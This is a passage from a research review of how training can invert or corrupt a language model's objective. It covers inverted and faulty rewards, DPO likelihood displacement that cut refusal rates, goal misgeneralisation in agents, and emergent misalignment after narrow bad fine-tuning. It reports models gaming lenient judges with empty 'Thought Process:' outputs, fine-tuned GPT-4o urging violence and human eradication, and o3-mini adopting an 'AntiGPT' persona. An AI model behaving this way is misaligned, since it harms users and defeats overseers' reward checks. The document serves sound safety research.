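Wu and colleagues compared the reward signals on problems that no model could have memorised. Their dataset, RandomCalculation, contains arithmetic expressions that a program builds from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and, separately, on 700 ten-step expressions, and held back 300 of each length for testing.

They used four kinds of reward, two of which have confusingly similar names. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 and the model's most common wrong answer is 15. In their simplest form, the rewards are:

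| Model's answer | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

To earn the "incorrect" reward, the model has to give one particular wrong answer, which usually means working through the problem and making its typical mistake. It earns the inverted reward for any answer except the right one.

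With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random and incorrect rewards, training was unstable, and the model stayed near its starting level or improved slightly. Those gains gradually disappeared as the problems lengthened from five steps to ten. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed rapidly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, although with correct rewards it did not beat the best of 16 attempts by its original version.

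This is the cleanest comparison in the literature, and it agrees with the programming experiment that an inverted signal is far more destructive than a random one. However, the incorrect reward also has a negative J (−0.4 if 40% of the model's wrong answers match the faulty key), and the model did not collapse. Shao and colleagues suggest that such a reward can even help, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so it reinforces mostly sound reasoning, and because the model has to produce a readable answer to earn any reward. Rad and colleagues' formula assumes that a checker's errors are random among wrong answers. When the errors favour answers that result from nearly correct work, an inverted reward need not make the model behave in the opposite way.

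### Failure and opposition

Pursuing an inverted objective well takes as much knowledge as pursuing the intended objective V. The collapsed models in these experiments don't demonstrate that knowledge, because they only had to stop giving right answers, which a model can do without knowing anything.

RandomCalculation shows how easy that is. Because the answers have long decimals, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for being close. An answer a to a problem with the right answer b earns

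$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right),$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One of their examples has an answer of about 8,586. An exact answer earns 1, an answer of 8,580 earns about 0.5, and an answer of 0 earns nothing. If the inverted reward is 1 minus this score, a model can get full marks on every such problem by always writing 0.

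The programming experiment has the same limitation, since its checker gave all wrong programs the same average reward, whether they contained a small mistake or deleted the user's files. Rad and colleagues' equations imply that with a negative J, training makes the model converge on whichever kind of wrong answer it already gave most often, regardless of how harmful it is.

A true-or-false test would be more informative than open-ended problems, on which a model scores about zero whether it can't find the right answer or always avoids it. On a true-or-false test, random guessing scores about 50%, and scoring 0% requires telling true from false as reliably as scoring 100% does.

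Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer, come closer to a graded objective. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training on negated rubrics lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less harm. But here too, the model may have scored near zero either because it learned to violate the criteria or because it stopped writing sensible answers.

These experiments therefore show that an inverted signal can destroy an ability that a random signal leaves intact. They are much weaker evidence that an inverted signal would produce a model that competently pursues the opposite objective. A medical assistant that collapsed like these models would give useless advice, as the indifferent assistant does. Training an assistant to pick the most harmful advice would require a signal that distinguishes bad answers from worse ones, as some reward models'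 scores do.

### How close real checkers come to zero

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for several real checkers, from which J follows directly:

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Mathematics reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 93.2% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
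| Weak judge, science rubrics | 95.6% | 19.8% | 0.76 |

All are well above zero, but these figures come from fixed sets of answers, and J can change as the model's answers change. Some language models used as judges accept a single punctuation mark, or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:" with nothing after it. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of right answers and 95% of these empty ones. Once all the model's wrong answers are empty, J is −0.11, even if the judge would reject most ordinary mistakes. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the model's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:".

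A test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, so its errors don't average out as random ones do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and criteria fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained two versions of a small programming model on 250 simple Python tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a tougher set of about a hundred.

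Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the tougher ones. During training on the tougher tests, about half of all programs passed them. If half of the programs are correct and the original tests accept all the correct ones, they also accept about 18% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of roughly 0.8. The true J may be higher, because when Zhang inspected the 2,821 programs that had earned an undeserved reward during training, only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed the tougher tests because of faults in those tests.

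The version trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the other version but scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. The upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Both versions improved on the original model. Wrong programs did not become more common with training, and nearly all the main types of error already appeared in the untrained models, so the leaky tests had mostly failed to correct existing mistakes.

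In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the tougher tests, so training encouraged only programs that were probably wrong. These cases were too scattered to outweigh the other groups. Two other small models gave similar results, and doubling the length of training did not make the wrong programs more common. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might learn to exploit the same gaps in the original tests.

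## Experiments where a correct signal produced the opposite behaviour

Training can reverse an objective even when the training algorithm receives correct information, not only when swapped labels or faulty checkers give it false information. In one set of experiments, a popular training method applied to correct comparisons made models do more of what the comparisons discouraged. In another, an agent trained on accurate rewards learned a habit that became harmful when its environment changed.

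### Lowering the probability of both answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It takes the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, in which a higher reward makes an answer likelier, and reads it backwards, so that a rise in an answer's probability implies a high reward. Training then fits these implied rewards to people's choices by minimising

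$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model's current probabilities and π₀ its original ones.

The formula depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 40% to 20% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%. The preferred answer was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now 20 times as likely, so training counts this as progress, even though the model gives the preferred answer half as often. Other answers have gained 39 percentage points, and the formula doesn't control which ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred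 one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

The direction depends on how the model represents the two answers. A language model has a vector for every token, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with an internal summary of the text so far. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the summary along the difference between their vectors. The subtraction cancels what the two vectors share, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

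A made-up case with two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, shows how. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0.5, −1), and training moves the summary by four times that amount:

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | 10% | +2 | 87% |
| No | (−1, 0) | 85% | −2 | 13% |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | 5% | −7 | under 0.01% |

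Training raised the odds of "No" over "Never" from 17 to about 2,500, as intended, but the model now outputs "Yes". If the rejected token had been "Yes", the difference would have been (−2, 0), and the probability would have shifted to "No" and "Never".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and a single pair of one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

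| Model | Training pair | Preferred token | Notable gains, apart from variants of the preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | none |

In the last row, the two answers were opposites, and the probability shifted to other spellings of "Yes", which is harmless. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to conflicts between training examples or to long answers, but neither was present here.

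### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The more worrying experiment used whole answers. Razin and colleagues tried to increase the refusal rates of two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the answers when both had the same label. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts.

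No pair in the data favoured compliance over refusal, but for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, as in the "No over Never" example. Training that made one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and the main alternative to refusing a request is to carry it out. Which refusal was labelled as preferred hardly mattered, since choosing it at random gave similar results.

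This is a partial inversion, since the Llama model still refused a third of the requests. But it now carried out requests that training was supposed to make it refuse, whereas the collapsed mathematics models only stopped giving right answers.

To find the responsible pairs, the researchers derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

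Each H is the sum of the model's internal summaries over all positions in an answer. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If H⁻ is (−1, 3) instead, the score is 0 − 10 = −10. Higher scores predict more displacement. In tests on groups of pairs from UltraFeedback, the higher a group's CHES score, the more the preferred answers' probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

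DPO raised refusal rates as intended when it was trained on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but with more than that the rates fell again. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer prevented the fall without discarding data, though refusal rates then rose less. Training on the fewest pairs worked best, which suggests that little of this dataset was useful to DPO.

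### Whether current methods still do it

Those models date from 2024 and are small by today's standards, but the problem has persisted. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods, and cites the 2024 refusal experiment as an example of harm. Its method makes small random changes to the model and looks for those that raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. This improved results on newer models such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3. *ACPO* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that handle images as well as text.

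The KL penalty is part of the cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO formula fits two different problems equally well. One penalises changes to the probabilities of all possible answers, as developers intend, while the other penalises changes only for answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every solution to the second problem cuts the probability of each answer in the dataset, good or bad, to at most 1/e (37%) of its original value. Replacing the KL penalty with one that is lowest when an answer's probability doesn't change removes this effect. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the replacement reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

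A stronger kind of reversal is possible in theory. In displacement, the preferred answer at least gains on the rejected one. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that DPO can put two answers in the wrong order even with unlimited, correctly generated data and perfect optimisation. Their example has three answers and a model with one adjustable number. Applied to the patient with chest pain, the rewards might be 3 for "call an ambulance", 2 for "see a doctor today" and 1 for "wait a week". Turning the number up makes the doctor likelier and the ambulance less likely. With β at 1 and equal probabilities at the start, the outcome depends on which answers the dataset compares:

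| Nearly all comparisons are between | Ambulance | Doctor | Wait | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Doctor and wait | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Ambulance and doctor | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |

In the second row, the model correctly learns that seeing a doctor beats waiting, but the ambulance answer becomes less likely as a result. Reinforcement learning on an accurate reward model would not have lowered the average. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers but far more possible answers, so they can't set each answer's probability independently either. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. When Gopalan and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on a different benchmark, DPO improved two Llama models' accuracy at ranking answers by about 14% and lowered the small Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy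 by about 8%.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of displacement in GRPO, the algorithm used in the experiments with random and inverted rewards. After one update, the probability of correct answers to some mathematics problems rose only slightly or even fell. This happened mostly when the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format, so that penalising them also penalised sound reasoning. Removing the penalties made correct answers more likely on most of these problems but lowered average performance by 1.3%, so the researchers reduced the penalty only on the tokens responsible. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same effect in agents that use search tools and attributes it to similar causes. Both papers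 describe a failure to learn, with no sign that the models came to prefer wrong answers.

### A goal that matches in training and reverses later

Displacement appears during training, but a learned objective can also agree with V throughout training and reverse only afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that receive correct feedback and keep their abilities in a new situation, but use them to pursue the wrong goal. This definition excludes systems that simply stop working in the new situation.

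Their clearest example came from an agent that Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues had built at DeepMind for another purpose, described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order it didn't know at the start. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order and sometimes disappeared partway through. Following the partner and remembering the route therefore earned high reward, and the agent learned to do both. In one test of 1,000 trials with two equally good routes, every circuit the agent completed followed the direction it had seen.

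Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly. Its total reward was well below zero, "far worse than a random policy". Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this environment. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen the agent keep repeating a wrong route from memory after a misleading partner left. They attributed this to its having met only near-perfect experts in training, and proposed training it with more varied ones.

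The learned goal, "follow the partner", was the same in both settings, but its correlation with V was strongly positive when the partner was an expert and strongly negative when the partner was an anti-expert. A medical assistant that had learned to agree with whichever doctor joined the conversation would likewise give excellent advice with a good doctor and dangerous advice with an incompetent one.

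In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent instead learned to run to the end of the level, neither seeking nor avoiding the coin it was meant to collect. Di Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, and Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end and usually ignored it. Making the coin invisible left the agent's score almost unchanged, so it had been collecting coins only by bumping into them. Placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent look for it anywhere.

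A calculation from the same paper shows how correct data can leave the sign of a preference undetermined. Alice dislikes expensive flights, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In both training examples she picks a non-stop flight. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, but an assistant that learns them books the worst flight on offer in the test. If the three features vary independently and equally, the scores that the two sets of weights give to flights have a correlation of 0.56. Among non-stop flights, where only price and timing differ, the correlation is −0.99.

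In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with a second goal after the first, and then had them choose between objects in 276 pairs. The agents' choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted about 90% of held-out preferences. They mostly chose objects that shared a prominent feature with a training goal, more often shape than colour, and early goals persisted through later training. Sometimes learning to value one feature made an agent value another less. Most of the learned goals resembled the intended one, which is evidence that agents that miss the intended goal don't just learn a random one instead.

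*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how to prevent an AI from learning the wrong goal. Ordinary training maximises average reward, and situations that expose a wrong goal may be too rare to affect the average. Training can instead minimise the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward, so that rare situations count too. The paper proves that this rules out goal misgeneralisation in its setting. In experiments on simple grids, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal solution.

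### How common each is, and who would notice

Some displacement is routine under DPO, and Razin and colleagues think it is often benign in general training, since DPO improves models' ability to follow instructions. Catastrophic displacement requires training pairs with similar answers, and an opposite answer that the model is already likely to give. Further safety training of a cautious model easily meets both conditions, because both answers the model writes for a prompt tend to be refusals. The training loss keeps improving, so it doesn't reveal the problem. But the refusal rate fell on the training prompts themselves, so rerunning those prompts would reveal it.

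Nobody knows how often goal misgeneralisation happens. Shah and colleagues say that their examples are weak evidence of its frequency, because they designed many of them to show the effect. According to a companion post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the anti-expert case needed "no coaxing at all", but others took repeated adjustment, and some attempts produced a model that behaved strangely without pursuing any clear goal. Of the paper's five main examples, the anti-expert is the only one with a reported score far below random. Reversal is probably rarer than pursuit of an unrelated goal, because it requires the cue the agent relies on to become misleading rather than just uninformative. An attacker who knew which cue a system relied on could deliberately make it misleading.

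This failure is also much harder to notice, because the intended goal and the learned one earn the same reward in any test that resembles training. An agent that will follow anyone behaves just like one that follows only good guides. A single trial with a bad guide would expose the difference, but someone has to think to run it. Shah and colleagues point out that a training environment always has many features that never vary, and that even in ordinary image classification, developers often fail to anticipate which ones matter.

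## Fine-tuning experiments that make models broadly harmful

The agent that followed an incompetent guide did damage in one kind of situation. It would be more worrying if trained models stored good conduct in a form that a small change could reverse in every situation. The argument from short descriptions depends on their doing so. Since 2025 researchers have tested this possibility on chatbots by studying emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

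### Insecure code and its side effects

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. For an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned, they had fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with insecure code without telling the user. The models gave themselves low scores when asked whether they were aligned with human values, so the researchers checked whether they were misaligned. Zvi Mowshowitz describes this in his blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*.

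*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in answer to questions unrelated to programming, GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humans. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues mixed their real results into a list of possible ones and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising.

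Several controls narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Training on the same insecure code had little effect if the user said they needed it for a computer security class, so the code alone can't be responsible. Models trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently from the insecure-code models. Training on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 911, produced some misalignment even though the lists contain no advice. When the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

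The researchers asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excluded incoherent answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

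Incoherent answers are common too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of their answers were misaligned, and another 4% to 18% were incoherent. Models trained on insecure code tend to be less coherent than those trained on bad advice.

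If every misaligned answer exactly reverses V and every other answer follows it, a model that gives a share q of misaligned answers has a correlation of 1 − 2q with V. On this scale from plus one to minus one, Betley and colleagues' rates of 20% and 6% correspond to 0.6 and 0.88. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the insecure-code model is much closer to V than to its opposite. A medical assistant with the same fault would usually give good advice but occasionally recommend something extremely harmful.

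### A villain among the model's features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. Training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and mathematics, produced it more strongly than training on code did. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, one model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

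They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity while it writes. Ten features stood out, and the strongest seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

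The same researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice. Inverting the reward in the arithmetic experiments only made the model stop giving right answers, but the o3-mini models became more misaligned as training went on. In their reasoning, they sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" or as "AntiGPT". They also became less coherent, so the researchers reported results from the last point at which under 5% of answers were incoherent. The outcomes probably differed because a model can fail at arithmetic by writing 0 every time, while bad legal advice still has to be legal advice, and people who give it on purpose usually mean harm.

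A reward is a single number, which gives a model far less information than thousands of written examples do. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models. The most effective feature they found was in Gemma 3 27B and is normally active on attempts to talk a chatbot into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice. By the formula above, 62% would give a correlation with V of −0.24 on the eight test questions, the only negative figure here. The best features in the other three models reached 35%, 25% and 16%.

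Only a fifth of the features they had hand-picked as promising had any such effect, though randomly chosen features had almost none. The effective features also produced different kinds of behavior. On the same question, one feature in Gemma 2 made the model demand universal worship, another made it prescribe how men and women should behave, and a third made it produce rhetoric for rallying a crowd. The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the ones whose removal reduced it most.

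To find out where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models, since the actual training data is undisclosed. The documents that activated the features most included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. But fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models harmful. The rate of harmful answers never exceeded 4.6%, and the run that reached it made 32% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents raised one model's rate to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. That fine-tuned model's rate reached only 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a villain from the original training to the role of assistant,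 rather than creating a new one.

### A persona that exists before the bad training

Most of this evidence comes from models that fine-tuning had already made harmful. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found a direction that distinguishes a misaligned model from the model it started as. According to Nadaf's summary, removing this direction at every layer cut the misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at one layer cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models they had trained on other data. These results don't show that the direction meant anything in the original model.

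Nadaf extracted directions from the internal activity of an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in the model's activity reflects how it represents the speaker. In each of four fields, including code and sport, four directions out of 5,120 captured most of this difference. The four fields' sets of directions overlapped by 51%, about 650 times as much as random sets would.

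The next experiments tested whether this set of directions, which Nadaf calls a subspace, causes misalignment. One removed the subspace from the activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. Another removed it from the weight updates.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad training | 27.7% |
| Bad training, subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Bad training, random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% |
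| Bad training of selected weights | 26.7% |
| The same, subspace removed from weight updates | 26.6% |
| No bad training, subspace added to activations | up to 45.4% |

The first and last results together are good evidence that this model contains a pattern for "reckless speaker" and that broad misalignment depends on it. But training reached the pattern just as easily when its weight updates could not point along it. Deleting the matching part of the weights after training also failed, as the behaviour returned with the same amount of steering as before. So even if harmful behaviour shows up along a few directions, the weights need not contain a corresponding switch that a fault could flip.

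Removing the subspace from activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, which it otherwise gave about 90% of the time. Nadaf can't tell whether the treatment removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent any bad character. In a model that was already misaligned, removing the subspace eliminated only about a third of the harmful answers.

Another problem is that the control needed to interpret the original finding also produced misaligned answers. When Nadaf trained the same model on code with an educational purpose, which should have been harmless, 4.5% to 8.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code.

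### The case against a general direction

If a single good-to-evil axis controlled a model's behavior, bad training would affect its answers to all questions, and models trained on different data would change in the same way. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any bad training, they measured how far the model's activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After training, they scored how harmful the answers were.

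After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to prompts close to the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. It was −0.07 for the original models, so the nearby prompts were not simply more likely to draw harmful answers before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer that gave the best result. Still, it is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model completely from good to evil.

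Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice from training data as short Python functions with the same content. One piece of advice told a user that starting an exercise routine disqualifies people from donating blood. Across the models and datasets they tested, training on the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the advice versions.

They then compared directions in Olmo-3.1-32B after training on different data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, an angle of about 40 degrees. Those for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.04. The medical model's misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3% when they removed its own direction, but rose to 15.3% when they removed the insecure-code direction instead. If the two directions were unrelated, removing the insecure-code direction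 should have had little effect, and the paper doesn't explain why the rate rose.

This conflicts less with Nadaf's results than it seems. Nadaf found that three misaligned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three had been trained on advice, which is where Li and colleagues also found agreement. Nadaf's evidence that code belongs with the other fields comes from the model before bad training, and it shows how the model represents a reckless programmer, not what it learns from insecure code. Training on bad advice may easily produce a shared pattern that training on insecure code produces only partly. OpenAI's toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o the researchers examined, including those trained on code, so whether code and advice change a model in the same way may also depend on the model.

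Li and colleagues also reject the idea of an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, harmfulness no longer depended consistently on distance. The correlation averaged −0.08, but it was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. The comparison shows that training and instruction work differently, but it doesn't rule out a persona that questions resembling the training might bring out more readily than others.

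Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the model's activity on a question before bad training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well it answered after the training. The answers were also weakly correlated, at around 0.3, with those of the base model. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore be older behaviour returning as fine-tuning weakens the safety training.

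One of their datasets, human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, supports this explanation. Training on the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and training on the most popular answers had the same effect to a lesser extent. It is hard to see good chemistry answers as evidence of a wicked author. The result also seems to conflict with Vetter and colleagues' failure to get the effect from human writing. Format may explain the difference, because the forum posts were real answers to real questions, while the web documents had to be paired with artificial questions.

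In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples reversed this, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. This apparent immunity arose because the safe answers, which the researchers had generated themselves, were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. Despite its sceptical title, the paper reproduces emergent misalignment, and the corrected experiment makes it look more persistent than the original one did. The researchers also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter (the small set of added weights that they trained), which an earlier paper had associated with the onset of misalignment. They found it in the first stage of training but not in the later two.

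If there is an axis, pushing a model towards its good end can have the opposite effect. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the evil persona during harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that training compensated by pushing the model the other way. Removing the evil persona direction, instead of steering against it, lowered misalignment. The experiment used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and one run per condition.

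### Eight kinds of bad behaviour

A single misalignment rate can't show whether a model has reversed everything or only some things. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items from outside the field of the training data. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen bad datasets and scored the change from the original model. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model went as far wrong as the test can measure. A competent inverted model should score close to 1 in every column. These are the averages over the thirteen datasets for five of the models, with four of the eight behaviours:

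| Model | All eight | Deception | Abuse | Hostility to humans | Mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No model comes near 1, and the two most recent ones changed least overall. Qwen3.8-27B may be a special case because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Gemma-4-31B became far more deceptive but otherwise changed little, which is at most a partial inversion. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

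Training on the insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, on average over these models, but it did increase discrimination. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours, so two models that look equally misaligned can have quite different faults.

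The same benchmark also provides the strongest quantitative evidence for a single axis. Domingues and colleagues found that the eight changes had a participation ratio (the measure of effective dimension introduced earlier) of 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the data were shuffled. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance and involved all eight behaviours in the same direction. The second was mostly deception and the third mostly help with weapons.

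The effective dimension of 1.63 describes how the eight models differ when they train on the same data, because the researchers subtracted each dataset's average profile before calculating it. Ministral changed a great deal on nearly everything and Qwen3.8 on nothing, and differences like that would produce one dominant dimension by themselves. The subtraction also removed the differences between datasets, where different kinds of misalignment would be most visible. The result shows that a model susceptible in one area tends to be susceptible in others. A reversal would be very easy if the figure described the space of objectives, but it doesn't show that a model's good conduct is a single quantity that can change sign.

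### Good traits in one bundle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, called the original finding that teaching a model to write bad code can make it evil possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he interpreted it as a sign that all good things were getting tangled up in "a central preference vector", even those that are partly a matter of competence, such as writing secure code. Teaching a model to write good code might then help to make it good.

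The hypothetical AI with ten values, each with a 2% chance of a flipped sign, shows why bundling would make both alignment and inversion easier:

| | Ten separate values | One bundle |
|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 82% | 98% |
| Some right, some reversed | 18% | 0% |
| All ten reversed | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2% |

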